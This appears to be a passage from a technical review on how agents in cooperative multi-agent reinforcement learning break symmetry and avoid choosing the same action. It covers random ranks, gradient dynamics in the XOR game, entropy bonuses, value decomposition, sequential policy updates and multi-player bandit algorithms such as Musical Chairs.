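Identical agents can also create temporary differences by comparing random numbers. In *Randomness is sometimes necessary for coordination* (Patil, Malegaonkar and Christensen, 2026), each agent draws a number between 0 and 1 at every step and broadcasts it. The numbers give each agent a different rank for that step. In the permutation game, the agent with the highest number could take action 1, the next one action 2, and so on.

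Random numbers help only if the agents share them. An agent that acts on a private number still samples its action independently, so the limit for shared policies applies. Once all agents know the numbers, each can choose its action based on the others' ranks.

Patil and colleagues also calculate how many random bits the agents need. If each of $n$ agents broadcasts $b$ bits, all their strings differ with probability

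$$\frac{2^b\,(2^b-1)\cdots(2^b-n+1)}{2^{nb}}.$$

The probability that ten agents all have different strings is about 84% with 8 bits and 99.9% with 16. The paper treats this as the probability of solving the permutation game, which is a slight underestimate because two agents with the same string could still draw different actions by luck. With no bits, the formula gives zero, but two agents tossing fair coins solve the XOR game half the time.

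In the neural network, the ranks determine which teammates an agent takes into account. The agent with the highest rank number considers only the tasks, while the agent with the lowest considers the tasks and all its teammates. This method solved the XOR game and the three-agent permutation game every time, under both sampling and greedy execution.

Six existing methods with shared policies succeeded 50% of the time with two agents and 22% with three when agents sampled their actions, and never succeeded when agents acted greedily. The sampling rates match the limits $2!/2^2$ and $3!/3^3$. Removing the ranks from the new method, or replacing them with random noise inside the network, lowered its success to the same rates.

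Randomness is necessary here, as Patil and colleagues argue, but only because their agents have no numbers or other lasting differences. Two numbered agents can solve the XOR game without it. Agents given random ranks also don't necessarily learn to use them. With about five agents, training on the permutation game no longer converged, even with extra rewards for partial progress.

### When agents fail, join or need replacing

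Fixed roles can reduce a team's reward when its membership changes. Suppose ten agents have divided ten targets and agent 4 fails. If all targets are worth the same, keeping the fixed division doesn't reduce the reward any further, because nine agents can cover only nine targets. If target 4 is worth as much as the other nine together, the team loses half its reward. Moving another agent to target 4 would recover almost all of that loss, but agents that have learned to choose targets by agent number alone won't move.

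A replacement for agent 4 can take over at once if it receives the same network and number. A network from another training run may have learned a different division of targets. If all divisions are equally likely, the replacement takes the vacant target one time in ten and otherwise collides with a teammate. Under an all-or-nothing reward, the team's average reward falls to 10% of the maximum. A fixed ordering of agents and actions prevents this, because everyone who follows it arrives at the same division.

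Adding an agent is harder, because a network trained with ten agent numbers has no entry for an eleventh. If the new agent is given agent 7's number, it makes the same choices as agent 7 whenever their observations match. With separate networks, the new agent needs its own trained network, and with HyperMARL it needs its own trained identity.

The remaining agents can instead renumber themselves when an agent fails. If agent 4 drops out, agent 5 becomes number 4, agent 6 becomes number 5, and so on. If the actions are in order of value, the team then leaves only the least valuable one vacant. But every agent has to notice the failure. If agent 5 misses it and keeps its old number, it chooses the same action as agent 6, which has become number 5. Boutilier favours conventions that agents never have to reconsider because they save computation, but such conventions don't suit a team whose members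 change.

With random ranks, agents that stop broadcasting drop out of the order automatically. Patil and colleagues trained a team of four on the landmark task Simple Spread and on a food-collection task, then ran the same network with two to eight agents. It outperformed two other methods that accept teams of different sizes on both tasks. Most of the other methods in the comparison could run only with four agents because their networks have a fixed input size.

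The ranks were not always responsible for this flexibility. In the food task, the network did about as well without them, probably because the agents' positions already told the agents apart. In a StarCraft experiment, the ranks made a large difference. After training on a map with five units per side, the network with ranks won 83% of battles on that map and 49.7% on a map with eight. Without ranks, it won every battle on the training map but none on the map with eight. This comparison covers only one pair of maps.

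In the permutation game itself, after training with two agents and three actions, the method never succeeded with three agents, while random choice would have succeeded 22% of the time.

Random ranks also depend on reliable communication at every step. Suppose three agents draw 0.9, 0.7 and 0.3 and should take actions 1, 2 and 3. If the third agent misses the first agent's message, it ranks itself second and takes action 2, the same action as the second agent.

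## How simultaneous learning leads agents to the same action

Agents with separate policies can divide the actions among themselves in any way, but they first have to find a division. They usually learn at the same time and from the same reward, so they often change their behaviour in the same way and end up choosing the same action again, only a different one from before. The XOR game is small enough to show this step by step.

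### Gradient learning in the XOR game

Let $\alpha$ be the probability that agent 1 takes action 1, and $\beta$ the probability that agent 2 does. The team earns its reward if exactly one of them takes action 1, so the expected reward is

$$J = \alpha(1-\beta) + \beta(1-\alpha).$$

In gradient learning, each agent repeatedly shifts its own probability in the direction that raises $J$, as if the other agent's policy were fixed. The two directions are

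$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \alpha} = 1 - 2\beta, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \beta} = 1 - 2\alpha.$$

If both agents favour action 1, both derivatives are negative, so both agents shift towards action 2. Suppose they start at $\alpha = 0.61$ and $\beta = 0.60$, and each step adds 0.05 times the derivative. After one step, $\alpha$ is 0.600 and $\beta$ is 0.589. Both have moved in the same direction, but the gap between them has grown from 0.010 to 0.011.

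With step size $\eta$, each step multiplies the difference $\alpha - \beta$ by $1 + 2\eta$ and the common bias $\alpha + \beta - 1$ by $1 - 2\eta$, which follows from subtracting and adding the two updates. In the example, the difference grows by 10% per step while the common bias shrinks by 10%. After 49 steps, agent 1 always takes action 1 and agent 2 always takes action 2. If the agents had started only 0.0001 apart, they would have needed 97 steps.

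Neural networks usually adjust scores that they then convert into probabilities, but the result is similar. If each agent adjusts its log-odds, $\theta_1 = \ln\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$ and $\theta_2 = \ln\frac{\beta}{1-\beta}$, in very small steps, then

$$\frac{d(\theta_1 - \theta_2)}{dt} = (\alpha - \beta)(1 - J).$$

The gap keeps widening as long as the agents differ at all and the reward is below 1.

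Two agents that start with exactly the same probability keep equal probabilities throughout learning, because each update only multiplies the difference between them, which is zero. From $\alpha = \beta = 0.6$, both probabilities move to 0.5, and the reward rises only from 0.48 to 0.5. Under exact gradients, two separate networks with identical starting weights therefore do no better than one shared network.

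When both probabilities are one half, both derivatives are zero, but the reward is at a saddle point rather than a maximum. If agent 1 raised its probability by 0.1 and agent 2 lowered its own by 0.1, the reward would rise to 0.52. If both raised their probabilities by 0.1, it would fall to 0.48. *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025) examines randomised equilibria more generally and finds that they are unstable under the learning rules it studies if another outcome would be better for every player.

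This instability explains how Fu and colleagues can prove that separate policies can learn an optimal solution. Their theorem concerns stochastic gradients, which agents estimate from sampled actions, and the proof relies on an earlier result that such learning can escape saddle points. Sampling errors make identical agents differ slightly, which lets them move away from the saddle point. Chance or the initial policies then determine which agent takes which action. In the four-agent permutation game, separate policies settled on one of the 24 solutions in all three of the researchers' runs.

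### Slower separation in larger teams

The same calculation for the permutation game shows why larger teams take longer to separate. Suppose $n$ agents start with nearly uniform policies. To a first approximation, the difference between two agents' probabilities for an action grows exponentially, at a rate proportional to

$$\frac{(n-2)!}{n^{n-2}}.$$

This is the probability that the other $n-2$ agents fill the $n-2$ actions that the pair leaves open. Unless they do, the reward is the same whether or not the two agents choose different actions. The probability is 1 for two agents, 0.125 for four and 0.0004 for ten.

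If the team instead earns $1/n$ of the maximum for each action that at least one agent chooses, the rate becomes $\frac{1}{n}\left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^{n-2}$. For ten agents this is 0.043, about a hundred times the rate under the all-or-nothing reward. These rates apply only early in learning, while the policies are close to uniform, but that is when the team has to break the symmetry.

### A bonus for randomness can keep agents together

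Training methods often add a bonus for randomness so that agents don't settle on an action too early. The bonus is usually a weight $w$ times the entropy of each policy. For two actions, the entropy is

$$H(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p),$$

which is highest for a fair coin. In the XOR game, the agents then maximise $J + w\,[H(\alpha) + H(\beta)]$.

Suppose the agents start at $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$ and each moves a small amount $x$ in opposite directions. The expected reward rises by $2x^2$, while each agent's entropy falls by about $2x^2$, which lowers the combined objective by about $4wx^2$ in total. Moving apart therefore increases the objective only if $w < 1/2$. Above this weight, the objective has a single maximum at $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$, so the agents end up choosing each action with equal probability, even if they started far apart.

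The table gives the policies at which the agents settle for different weights, assuming agent 1 is the one that specialises in action 1.

| Weight $w$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Average reward when sampling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| 0.4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 0.75 |
| Above 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Below the threshold, greedy execution after training brings the reward back to 1. Above it, greedy execution doesn't help because neither agent has a preferred action.

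Fu and colleagues trained their separate policies with a weight of 0.01, far below the threshold. But the threshold is proportional to the reward, so if success in the XOR game earned 0.02 instead of 1, the same weight would be enough to keep the agents at one half.

*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) proves a general version of this result. In any cooperative task, if each agent has a separate adjustable score for every action in every situation, there is a finite weight on entropy regularization above which gradient learning always leads to the same joint policy. This policy treats interchangeable actions alike. In the XOR game, swapping the names of the two actions changes nothing, so each agent must give both the same probability.

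Forkel and colleagues see this as an advantage because they want agents from separate training runs to be able to work together. In the cooking game Overcooked, such agents could still improve as the weight rose to 0.5, while the earlier studies the paper cites used at most 0.1. The researchers therefore recommend testing much higher weights than usual.

That advice suits tasks with a good symmetric solution. In one of the paper's example games, two actions earn 2 if the agents match and lose 2 if they don't, but a third action always earns 1. Agents that treat the first two actions alike can both choose the third. The XOR game has no such safe action. High entropy doesn't even help agents from different XOR teams work together. Two agents that choose each action with equal probability succeed half the time, and so do two agents from randomly chosen teams that each learned one of the two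 plans.

### Agents that treat each other as part of the environment

Many agents learn the values of actions instead of adjusting probabilities directly. In Q-learning, an agent keeps an estimate $Q(a)$ of the reward for each action $a$. After taking the action and receiving reward $r$, it moves the estimate towards $r$:

$$Q(a) \leftarrow Q(a) + \lambda\,(r - Q(a)),$$

where $\lambda$ is the learning rate. This is the version for a single choice, without later states. An independent learner applies the rule to its own actions only. It treats its teammates as part of the environment, although their behaviour changes as they learn.

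Suppose three robots serve three targets, and the team earns 1 for each target with a robot on it. Robots 1 and 2 are both on target A, robot 3 is on C, and B is free, so the team earns 2. All three occasionally explore. Whenever robot 1 tries B while robot 2 stays on A, the team earns 3, so robot 1 learns that B is worth about 3 and A about 2. Robot 2 learns the same from its own exploration. If both update from a batch of such experience and then act greedily, they both move to B. Target A is now free, so the team still earns 2, and both robots can move back to A after the next batch.

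Each robot's estimate was correct if its teammate stayed where it was. If the robots update after every step instead, one exploratory move can separate them. When robot 1 tries B while robot 2 stays on A, both receive the team reward of 3, which raises robot 1's estimate for B and robot 2's estimate for A. Both robots then have a reason to repeat those actions.

Claus and Boutilier (1998), in *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems*, studied this process in a two-agent game that gives both agents a reward of 10 if their actions match and 0 otherwise. With two actions, this is the XOR game with one agent's labels swapped and a larger reward. If both agents explore uniformly, each receives 10 half the time whichever action it takes, so its value estimates for both actions approach 5. Random errors may still leave an agent with a slight preference, but Claus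 and Boutilier note that these preferences "need not be coordinated".

The agents did much better when they chose higher-valued actions more often and gradually reduced their exploration. Over 100 trials, independent learners coordinated quickly and reached each of the two solutions about half the time. Once one solution became slightly more common, both agents received more reward for their actions in it and chose those actions more often.

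Claus and Boutilier also tested agents that observed each other's actions and learned a value for every joint action, but these agents learned only slightly faster than independent learners. To compare its own two actions, such an agent still has to average over the actions it expects its teammate to take, which gives roughly the same values as independent learning. The joint-action values show that (1, 2) and (2, 1) are both good, but not which one the teammate will pursue.

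*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) distinguishes several coordination problems, three of which can produce action conflicts. In a Pareto-selection problem, the team has at least two incompatible optimal solutions, meaning that it earns less if its agents follow different ones. Having several optimal solutions isn't enough to cause this problem. In one version of the paper's penalty game, two agents have two equally good actions each, and all four combinations are optimal, so the agents don't need to agree on one. The XOR game does have the problem, because two of the four combinations earn nothing.

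The second problem is non-stationarity, which means that the value of an action changes as teammates learn, as in the example with three robots. The third, alter-exploration, arises when agents react to a teammate's exploratory move as if its policy had changed. Under an all-or-nothing reward, one agent's exploration makes every teammate's action look bad. If some teammates then switch actions, the others receive misleading rewards too. Matignon and colleagues call this a vicious circle and suggest that agents could explore at the same time or learn in a way less sensitive to each other's exploration.

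Fulda and Ventura, in *Predicting and Preventing Coordination Problems in Cooperative Q-learning Systems*, give conditions under which these problems cannot keep the team from an optimal solution. Each agent must learn a best response to the others, no inferior action may look better than an agent's part of the best joint action, and only one joint action can be best. The XOR game violates the last condition. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so Claus and Boutilier's agents could still coordinate.

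### Value decomposition

During centralised training, a team can learn one value $Q_{\text{tot}}$ for each joint action. Value decomposition builds this team value from the agents' separate values. VDN, the simplest method, adds them, while QMIX combines them with a network in which raising one agent's value never lowers the team value.

These methods follow a rule called individual-global-max, which requires the best joint actions to be exactly those in which every agent takes an action that its own value function rates highest. After training, the agents can then act greedily on their own values and together choose a joint action with the highest team value.

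Fu and colleagues prove that no decomposition that follows this rule can represent the payoffs of the XOR game. If one did, both (1, 2) and (2, 1) would be best joint actions. If agent 1 valued action 1 above action 2, it would take action 1 in every best joint action, which rules out (2, 1). If it valued action 2 more, that would rule out (1, 2). The same argument applies to agent 2, so both agents would have to value their two actions equally. Every combination would then consist of highest-valued actions, so (1, 1) would also be a best joint action, although it earns 0.

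The proof holds whether or not the agents share a network. The team can still choose well, because the agents need to find only one good joint action. For example, VDN could give agent 1 the values 0.5 and 0 for actions 1 and 2, and agent 2 the values 0 and 0.5.

| Joint action | Actual reward | Sum of the agents' values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 0.5 |
| (1, 2) | 1 | 1 |
| (2, 1) | 1 | 0 |
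| (2, 2) | 0 | 0.5 |

Three of the four sums are wrong, but greedy agents choose (1, 2) and earn the full reward.

Whether the agents learn such values depends on the joint actions they learn from. If all four are equally common, VDN's best fit assigns each a value of 0.5, which gives the agents no reason to prefer any action. Fu and colleagues trained VDN, QMIX and the more flexible QPLEX on such data, and none of them reproduced the payoffs in any of six runs.

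The agents then collected their own experience by acting greedily most of the time. All three methods learned a value close to 1 for either (1, 2) or (2, 1). The errors of VDN and QMIX across the whole payoff table grew during training, because the agents rarely took the other joint actions and the estimated values of those actions could become arbitrary. The limits of value decomposition therefore don't by themselves prevent a team from finding a good joint action, although Fu and colleagues blame them for the poor results of QMIX and QPLEX in Bridge.

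Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, studied a version of QMIX without its restriction on how agents' values combine, so raising an agent's value can lower the team value. This version can represent the XOR payoffs, but the actions that the agents individually value most may not form a good joint action. The paper proves that if agents act almost greedily while learning, solutions that fit the payoffs but lead to the wrong joint action are unstable. However, the proof assumes there is only one best joint action, so it doesn't cover the XOR game.

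### What pairwise values add in dispersion games

Another way to represent more payoffs is to assign values to the combined actions of small groups of agents. *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues, 2019) tested this in dispersion games where six agents choose between two actions. In the first game, the reward is the number of agents on the less popular action, from 0 to 3. In the sparse version, the team earns 3 for an even split and 0 otherwise.

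The researchers trained small networks on 100,000 randomly drawn joint actions and repeated each experiment ten times. They compared values for single agents with values for groups of two or three, using either a few of the possible groups or all of them. In the first game, the networks ranked the joint actions almost perfectly when they used all pairs or all triples, but not when they used a random partition into separate pairs or triples. In the sparse game, the ranking was similar but the values were much less accurate.

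Each action is equally good on average, so the sum of single-agent values is the same for an even split as for all six agents choosing one action. Pairwise values can be higher for pairs of agents that choose different actions. There are 9 such pairs in a 3–3 split, 8 in a 4–2 split, 5 in a 5–1 split and none if all agents choose the same action. The table gives the best least-squares fit of a sum of pairwise values when all joint actions are equally common.

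| Split | Reward, first game | Pairwise fit | Reward, sparse game | Pairwise fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3–3 | 3 | 2.63 | 3 | 1.50 |
| 4–2 | 2 | 2.25 | 0 | 1.13 |
| 5–1 | 1 | 1.13 | 0 | 0.00 |
| 6–0 | 0 | −0.75 | 0 | −1.88 |

The even split ranks highest in both games. In the sparse game, however, a 4–2 split appears three quarters as good as an even one, although it earns no reward.

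Castellini and colleagues also tested a game in which the team earns a reward only if exactly one of six agents sends a telegram. None of the decompositions represented the game accurately. They correctly ranked the six best joint actions equally, but their estimates for the case in which nobody sends a telegram were badly wrong.

Even a perfect ranking doesn't solve the coordination problem. Six agents can split evenly between two actions in 20 ways, and all 20 have the same correct value. The agents still have to choose one split together, either through a central search over the pairwise values or by exchanging information before they act.

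### Updating one agent at a time

If agents take turns updating their policies, each can respond to what its teammates have just learned. Kuba and colleagues illustrate this with two agents that each draw a number from a normal distribution with variance 1 and earn the product $r = a_1 a_2$. The means start at −0.25 and 0.25, so the expected reward is −0.0625.

Agent 1 should raise its mean because agent 2's is positive, and agent 2 should lower its mean because agent 1's is negative. The example's limit on policy changes lets each mean move by at most 1. If both agents move that far at once, their means become 0.75 and −0.75, and the expected reward falls to −0.5625. If agent 1 moves first, agent 2 responds to agent 1's new mean of 0.75 by raising its own to 1.25, and the expected reward rises to about 0.94.

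The same happens in the XOR game. Suppose both agents take action 1 with probability 0.6 and can change that probability by up to 0.5 per update. If they update together, both drop to 0.1, and the expected reward falls from 0.48 to 0.18. If agent 1 drops to 0.1 first, agent 2's best response is to always take action 1, and the expected reward rises to 0.9. Taking turns lets agents that started out identical learn different policies, even with exact gradients.

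Kuba and colleagues base their method on a decomposition of the team's advantage, the amount by which a joint action beats the team's current average. For two agents,

$$A(a_1, a_2) = A_1(a_1) + A_2(a_1, a_2),$$

where $A_1$ is the gain from agent 1's action while agent 2 keeps to its policy, and $A_2$ is the further gain from agent 2's action once agent 1's is known. If both agents toss fair coins in the XOR game, agent 1's choice of action 1 gains nothing by itself. Agent 2 then adds 0.5 by choosing action 2 or loses 0.5 by choosing action 1.

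In theory, if the agents know the advantages exactly and penalise large policy changes, a full round of such updates never lowers the expected reward, because an agent that finds no improvement can leave its policy unchanged. But the team may still not find the best joint action. In the XOR game, two agents that both start by choosing each action with probability exactly one half never change their policies, because neither can raise the expected reward alone.

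Kuba and colleagues reweight data collected before the earlier agents' updates, which can make the estimates very noisy in large teams. *SAT* (2026), a method for teams of language models, instead evaluates each agent's update with data from the partly updated team. This avoids stale data but requires new samples for every agent in the round.

Parameter sharing also interferes with sequential updates. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2025) point out in *Improving monotonic optimization in heterogeneous multi-agent reinforcement learning* that if several agents share a network, updating the first also changes the others before their turn. The later reweighting then starts from the wrong policies. Sequential updates therefore work best with separate networks, which the XOR game requires anyway unless the agents have numbers or other differences to tell them apart.

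Agents may also benefit from policy changes of different sizes. *Multi-Agent Trust Region Policy Optimisation* (Shek, Shi and Tokekar, 2026) lets agents share one total limit on how much their policies may change in a round. One of its two variants gives priority to the agents with the largest expected improvement per unit of change. Both variants improved final performance by more than 22.5% over a method that gives every agent the same limit. These results provide little evidence about action conflicts, since the paper's four-agent matrix game gives the highest reward when all agents choose the same action.

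Some recent methods update all agents at once instead of in turn. *Multi-Agent Guided Policy Optimization* (2025) does this using a central policy during training, and shows that its updates are equivalent to sequential ones. *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration* (2026) needs simultaneous updates because it compares all policy changes with one common reference policy, which would keep shifting if the agents took turns.

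### When the sampled joint actions are unrepresentative

Agents can also learn the wrong action because of an unlucky batch of data. Corrado and Hanna (2025), in *Centralized Adaptive Sampling for Reliable Co-Training of Independent Multi-Agent Policies*, call this joint sampling error. In their example, two agents choose between A and B. Each receives 12 if both choose A and 2 if both choose B. If they differ, the agent choosing A receives 0 and the other receives 6. Against a teammate that chooses A or B with equal probability, A earns 6 on average and B earns 4, so both agents should learn to choose A.

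Suppose the agents play four times, with agent 1 choosing A, B, A, B and agent 2 choosing B, A, B, A. Each has tried both actions equally often, but A always earned 0 and B always earned 6. Both therefore shift towards B, away from the best outcome. If each agent chooses by flipping a fair coin, they choose different actions in all four rounds in one of every 16 batches on average.

The agents can't prevent this by balancing their own choices. If each always takes the action it has sampled too rarely, and they start with different actions, they alternate between (A, B) and (B, A) and never see what happens when they choose the same action.

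Corrado and Hanna's remedy, CoSER, uses a central policy to choose joint actions while the agents collect data. This policy starts with the same probabilities as the agents' separate policies, then repeatedly raises the probability of joint actions that are too rare in the data so far. The agents update their own policies from this more balanced data and act separately after training.

With fixed policies, CoSER needed 30% to 50% fewer samples than ordinary sampling to reach the same joint sampling error. The researchers then trained agents 100 times in each of several games. CoSER raised the success rate by 15 percentage points in a small grid world, by 19 in a task where agents push a boulder together, and by 10 in a food-collection task. Balancing each agent's actions separately lowered the success rate in the grid world by 20 points, didn't help with the boulder, and helped only slightly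 with the food.

Corrado and Hanna changed the rewards in some of these games so that accurate gradients would lead the agents to the best solution. The results therefore show how much unrepresentative data can hurt learning when the problem is otherwise favourable. CoSER is also hard to use in large teams because its central policy needs an output for every joint action, which means ten billion outputs for ten agents with ten actions each.

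The tasks in these experiments mainly reward agents for acting together, and the benefit may not carry over to tasks that require different actions. In the XOR game, two agents that each choose either action with probability one half need an unbalanced batch to develop different preferences. If (1, 2) occurs more often than (2, 1) by chance, the estimated gradients push agent 1 towards action 1 and agent 2 towards action 2, but these pushes cancel out if both occur equally often. CoSER balances the data, so identical agents would probably take longer to develop different preferences.

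## Drawing again until nobody collides

Agents can also end up on different actions by chance, without changing their networks, if they can choose again after a collision. Researchers have studied this mainly in the multi-player bandit, a problem named after slot machines. In each round, $n$ players each pull one of the same $k$ arms at the same time, where $k$ is at least $n$. A player alone on an arm receives a random reward between 0 and 1, and some arms give higher rewards on average. Players on the same arm collide and receive nothing. *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits* (Boursier and Perchet, 2022) traces the interest in this problem to radio devices that share a set of channels and lose their messages when two transmit on the same channel.

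The usual measure of performance is regret, the reward that the players lose compared with a team that occupies the $n$ best arms from the start. If the arms pay $\mu_1 \ge \mu_2 \ge \dots \ge \mu_k$ on average and player $i$ receives $r_i(t)$ in round $t$, the regret after $T$ rounds is

$$R(T) = T\sum_{j=1}^{n}\mu_j - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n} r_i(t)\right].$$

Suppose two devices choose among three channels that carry a message 90%, 80% and 30% of the time. If they split the two best channels between them, they deliver 1.7 messages per round on average. The regret grows by 1.7 when both use the best channel, because nothing gets through, but by only 0.5 when one uses the best channel and the other the worst.

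In the easier versions of the problem, players learn after each pull whether they collided. In the hardest version, they see only their own reward, so a zero can mean either a collision or a bad arm. Five zeros in a row on the 90% channel almost certainly mean that another device is there, but a device alone on the 30% channel gets five zeros in a row 17% of the time.

Even this version gives agents more information than a team reward does. The players share a goal, because regret counts their total reward, but a collision lowers only the rewards of the players involved. A team reward doesn't show who collided. The bandit also has only one state, so its players face the same arms at every step. Two robots that head for the same target change their positions and face a different choice at the next step.

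### Random orthogonalisation and Musical Chairs

Suppose $n$ players already know the $n$ best arms and only have to divide them. In random orthogonalisation, each player draws one of these arms uniformly at random. In the next round, it pulls the same arm if it was alone and draws again if it collided. A player that has found a free arm can therefore lose it if another player draws the same one.

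*Multi-Player Bandits* (Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak, 2015) introduced Musical Chairs to this field, a method that removes that weakness. Each player draws arms until it is alone on one, then stays there for good, even if others collide with it later.

For example, three players draw arms B, B and C. Player 3 is alone on C and keeps it. In the second round, player 1 draws A and keeps it, while player 2 draws C and collides with player 3, who stays. Player 2 draws A in the third round and collides with player 1, then draws B in the fourth, which settles all three players. Under random orthogonalisation, player 3 would have given up C after the second round.

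The next table gives the probability of each outcome of a round with three arms. The probabilities come from counting the equally likely draws of the players who have not settled.

| Players not yet settled | None settles | One settles | Two settle | Three settle | Average rounds still needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 1/9 | 2/3 | 0 | 2/9 | 3.75 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | | 3.5 |
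| 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | | | 3 |

Let $E_k$ be the average number of rounds needed when $k$ players are still unplaced. The last player hits the one free arm with probability 1/3, so $E_1 = 3$. With two players left, $E_2 = 1 + \frac{1}{3}E_2 + \frac{4}{9}E_1$, which gives 3.5. With all three, $E_3 = 1 + \frac{1}{9}E_3 + \frac{2}{3}E_2 = 3.75$. Placing the last player takes the largest share of these rounds, because that player doesn't know which arm is free.

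With three players, random orthogonalisation needs 4.5 rounds on average, the same as if all three redrew every time. When one player stays and two redraw, two of their nine possible draws fill both remaining arms, and this 2/9 chance of success is the same as for three fresh draws. Staying helps with four players, where random orthogonalisation takes 8.9 rounds on average, compared with 10.7 if everyone redraws and 5.5 with Musical Chairs.

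For any number of players, a short argument bounds the time that Musical Chairs takes. Suppose $u$ of the $n$ players have not settled, so $u$ arms are free. One of these players draws a free arm with probability $u/n$, and the other $u-1$ all avoid that arm with probability $(1-1/n)^{u-1}$, which is at least $1/e$. It therefore settles with probability at least $u/(en)$, and on average at least $u^2/(en)$ players settle in the round. Now define

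$$V(u) = en\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{u^2}\right).$$

If $D$ players settle, $V$ falls by at least $enD/u^2$, so it falls by at least 1 per round on average. It starts below $en\,\pi^2/6$ and ends at 0, so everyone settles in less than $4.5n$ rounds on average. For ten players, an exact calculation gives an average of 15.7 rounds.

### Finding the best arms first

Players usually don't know which arms are best, or even how many other players there are. In the full algorithm by Rosenski and colleagues, everyone starts by pulling arms uniformly at random for $T_0$ rounds. Each player ranks the arms by their average reward in rounds without a collision. It also counts these rounds, because their share reveals the number of players. With six players and ten arms, a player avoids the other five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$. A player that observes a collision-free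 share $q$ can solve for the number of players:

$$n = 1 + \frac{\ln q}{\ln(1 - 1/k)}.$$

After this phase, the players run Musical Chairs on the $n$ best arms. Rosenski and colleagues prove that if $T_0$ is large enough, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ every player correctly identifies these arms and the number of players. In that case, the expected regret is at most $nT_0 + 2e^2n^2$ however long the game lasts, and almost all of it comes from the learning phase.

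The required $T_0$ can be very large. With ten arms, a gap of 0.05 between the last arm worth taking and the next one, and $\delta = 0.05$, the formula gives about 575,000 rounds. In the experiments, 3,000 rounds were enough for six players and ten arms with gaps of at least 0.05. Over 20 repetitions of 50,000 rounds, average regret stopped growing after the learning phase, while it kept growing under MEGA, an earlier method whose players never stop exploring and colliding.

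Players who never leave their arms cannot adapt when the group changes, so Rosenski and colleagues restart the algorithm at fixed times on a shared clock. If $x$ players arrive or leave in total, regret grows roughly like $\sqrt{xT}$. The restarts hurt performance in short games. When players kept arriving and leaving, MEGA did better over 500,000 rounds, but the restarting method did better over six million.

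But MEGA can fail badly. Suppose a second player arrives long after the first has settled on the better of two arms. The newcomer collides whenever it tries that arm, so it never learns the arm's value. By the time the first player leaves, the newcomer rarely explores, so it stays on the worse arm.

*Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (2025) handles arrivals and departures by having players track which arms are occupied. In its analysis, a player can be almost sure that an arm has become free after pulling it $1141 \ln T$ times, or nearly 16,000 times in a game of a million rounds. Such constants are usually pessimistic, but this one shows that a single collision is weak evidence when players come and go.

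### Why ordinary bandit learners can keep colliding

A player could also ignore the others and run an algorithm designed for one player, such as UCB. UCB scores each arm by its average reward so far plus a bonus that shrinks with every pull of that arm, then pulls the arm with the highest score. Suppose two players have the same record of pulls and rewards, which can easily happen after a few rounds with rewards of 0 or 1. They compute the same scores, so they pull the same arm and both receive 0. Their records stay the same, so they collide again. They could separate only if two arms tied exactly for the highest score and they broke the tie at random.

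According to Boursier and Perchet, such selfish players did well on average in experiments, but in some runs their regret grew in proportion to the number of rounds. They had earlier proved such linear regret for idealised machines that can distinguish any two numbers, however close. They say it is still an open question whether the same holds for real computers.

If the players have agreed on ranks, which work like the agent numbers discussed earlier, player 1 can take the best arm, player 2 the second best, and so on. They can also rotate through the best arms so that each player gets a turn on every one. Either way, they have to agree on the order of the arms. If player 1 prefers A to B and player 2 prefers B to A, both pull A, because it is player 1's best arm and player 2's second best.

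### Collisions as messages

Players who can detect collisions can also use them to communicate. Suppose player 1 wants to tell player 2 that an arm's average reward is 0.625, which is 0.101 in binary. Player 2 stays on its own arm for three rounds. Player 1 picks the same arm in the first and third rounds and a different arm in the second, so player 2 reads collision, no collision, collision as 1, 0, 1. The players must have already agreed who sends when, which requires ranks. Boursier and Perchet describe how players can get ranks from an opening phase based on Musical Chairs.

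Both players lose a reward with each 1, but sharing estimates saves much more in a long game because the players don't all have to test every arm themselves. A central controller's regret must grow at least in proportion to $\ln T$. SIC-MMAB, the method that introduced collisions as messages, came within a constant factor of this lower bound, and a later method called DPE1 matched it exactly as $T$ grows. In DPE1, one leader does all the exploring and sends messages only when its list of best arms changes. Researchers first thought that separate players would have to lose about $n$ times as much as a central controller, and this factor remains for players who make no use of collisions.

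These results concern very long games. Boursier and Perchet warn that the reward lost to sending messages rises steeply as the number of players or arms grows and as the differences between arms shrink. They consider most of these algorithms unrealistic for actual radio networks.

DPE1's leader loses more reward than the other players because it alone tests bad arms. *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) divides the exploration equally, which lowers the largest individual regret from the order of $k \ln T$ to $\frac{k}{n} \ln T$. Players exchange estimates only when their uncertainty has shrunk by a set factor, and they send only the change since the last exchange. The number of bits they send grows like $\ln \ln T$, which is almost constant. In simulations, the method had lower individual regret than DPE1, and it beat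 SIC-MMAB on group regret, individual regret and communication.

Players can send messages by colliding even if they see only their own rewards and an adversary has fixed those rewards in advance. Earlier researchers had conjectured that regret in this setting must grow at least like $T^{2/3}$, even with two players. Gan (2026) disproved this in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness* with a strategy whose regret grows like $\sqrt{T}$, apart from logarithmic factors. Ignoring constants and those factors, regret over a million rounds would be 1,000 rather than at least 10,000.

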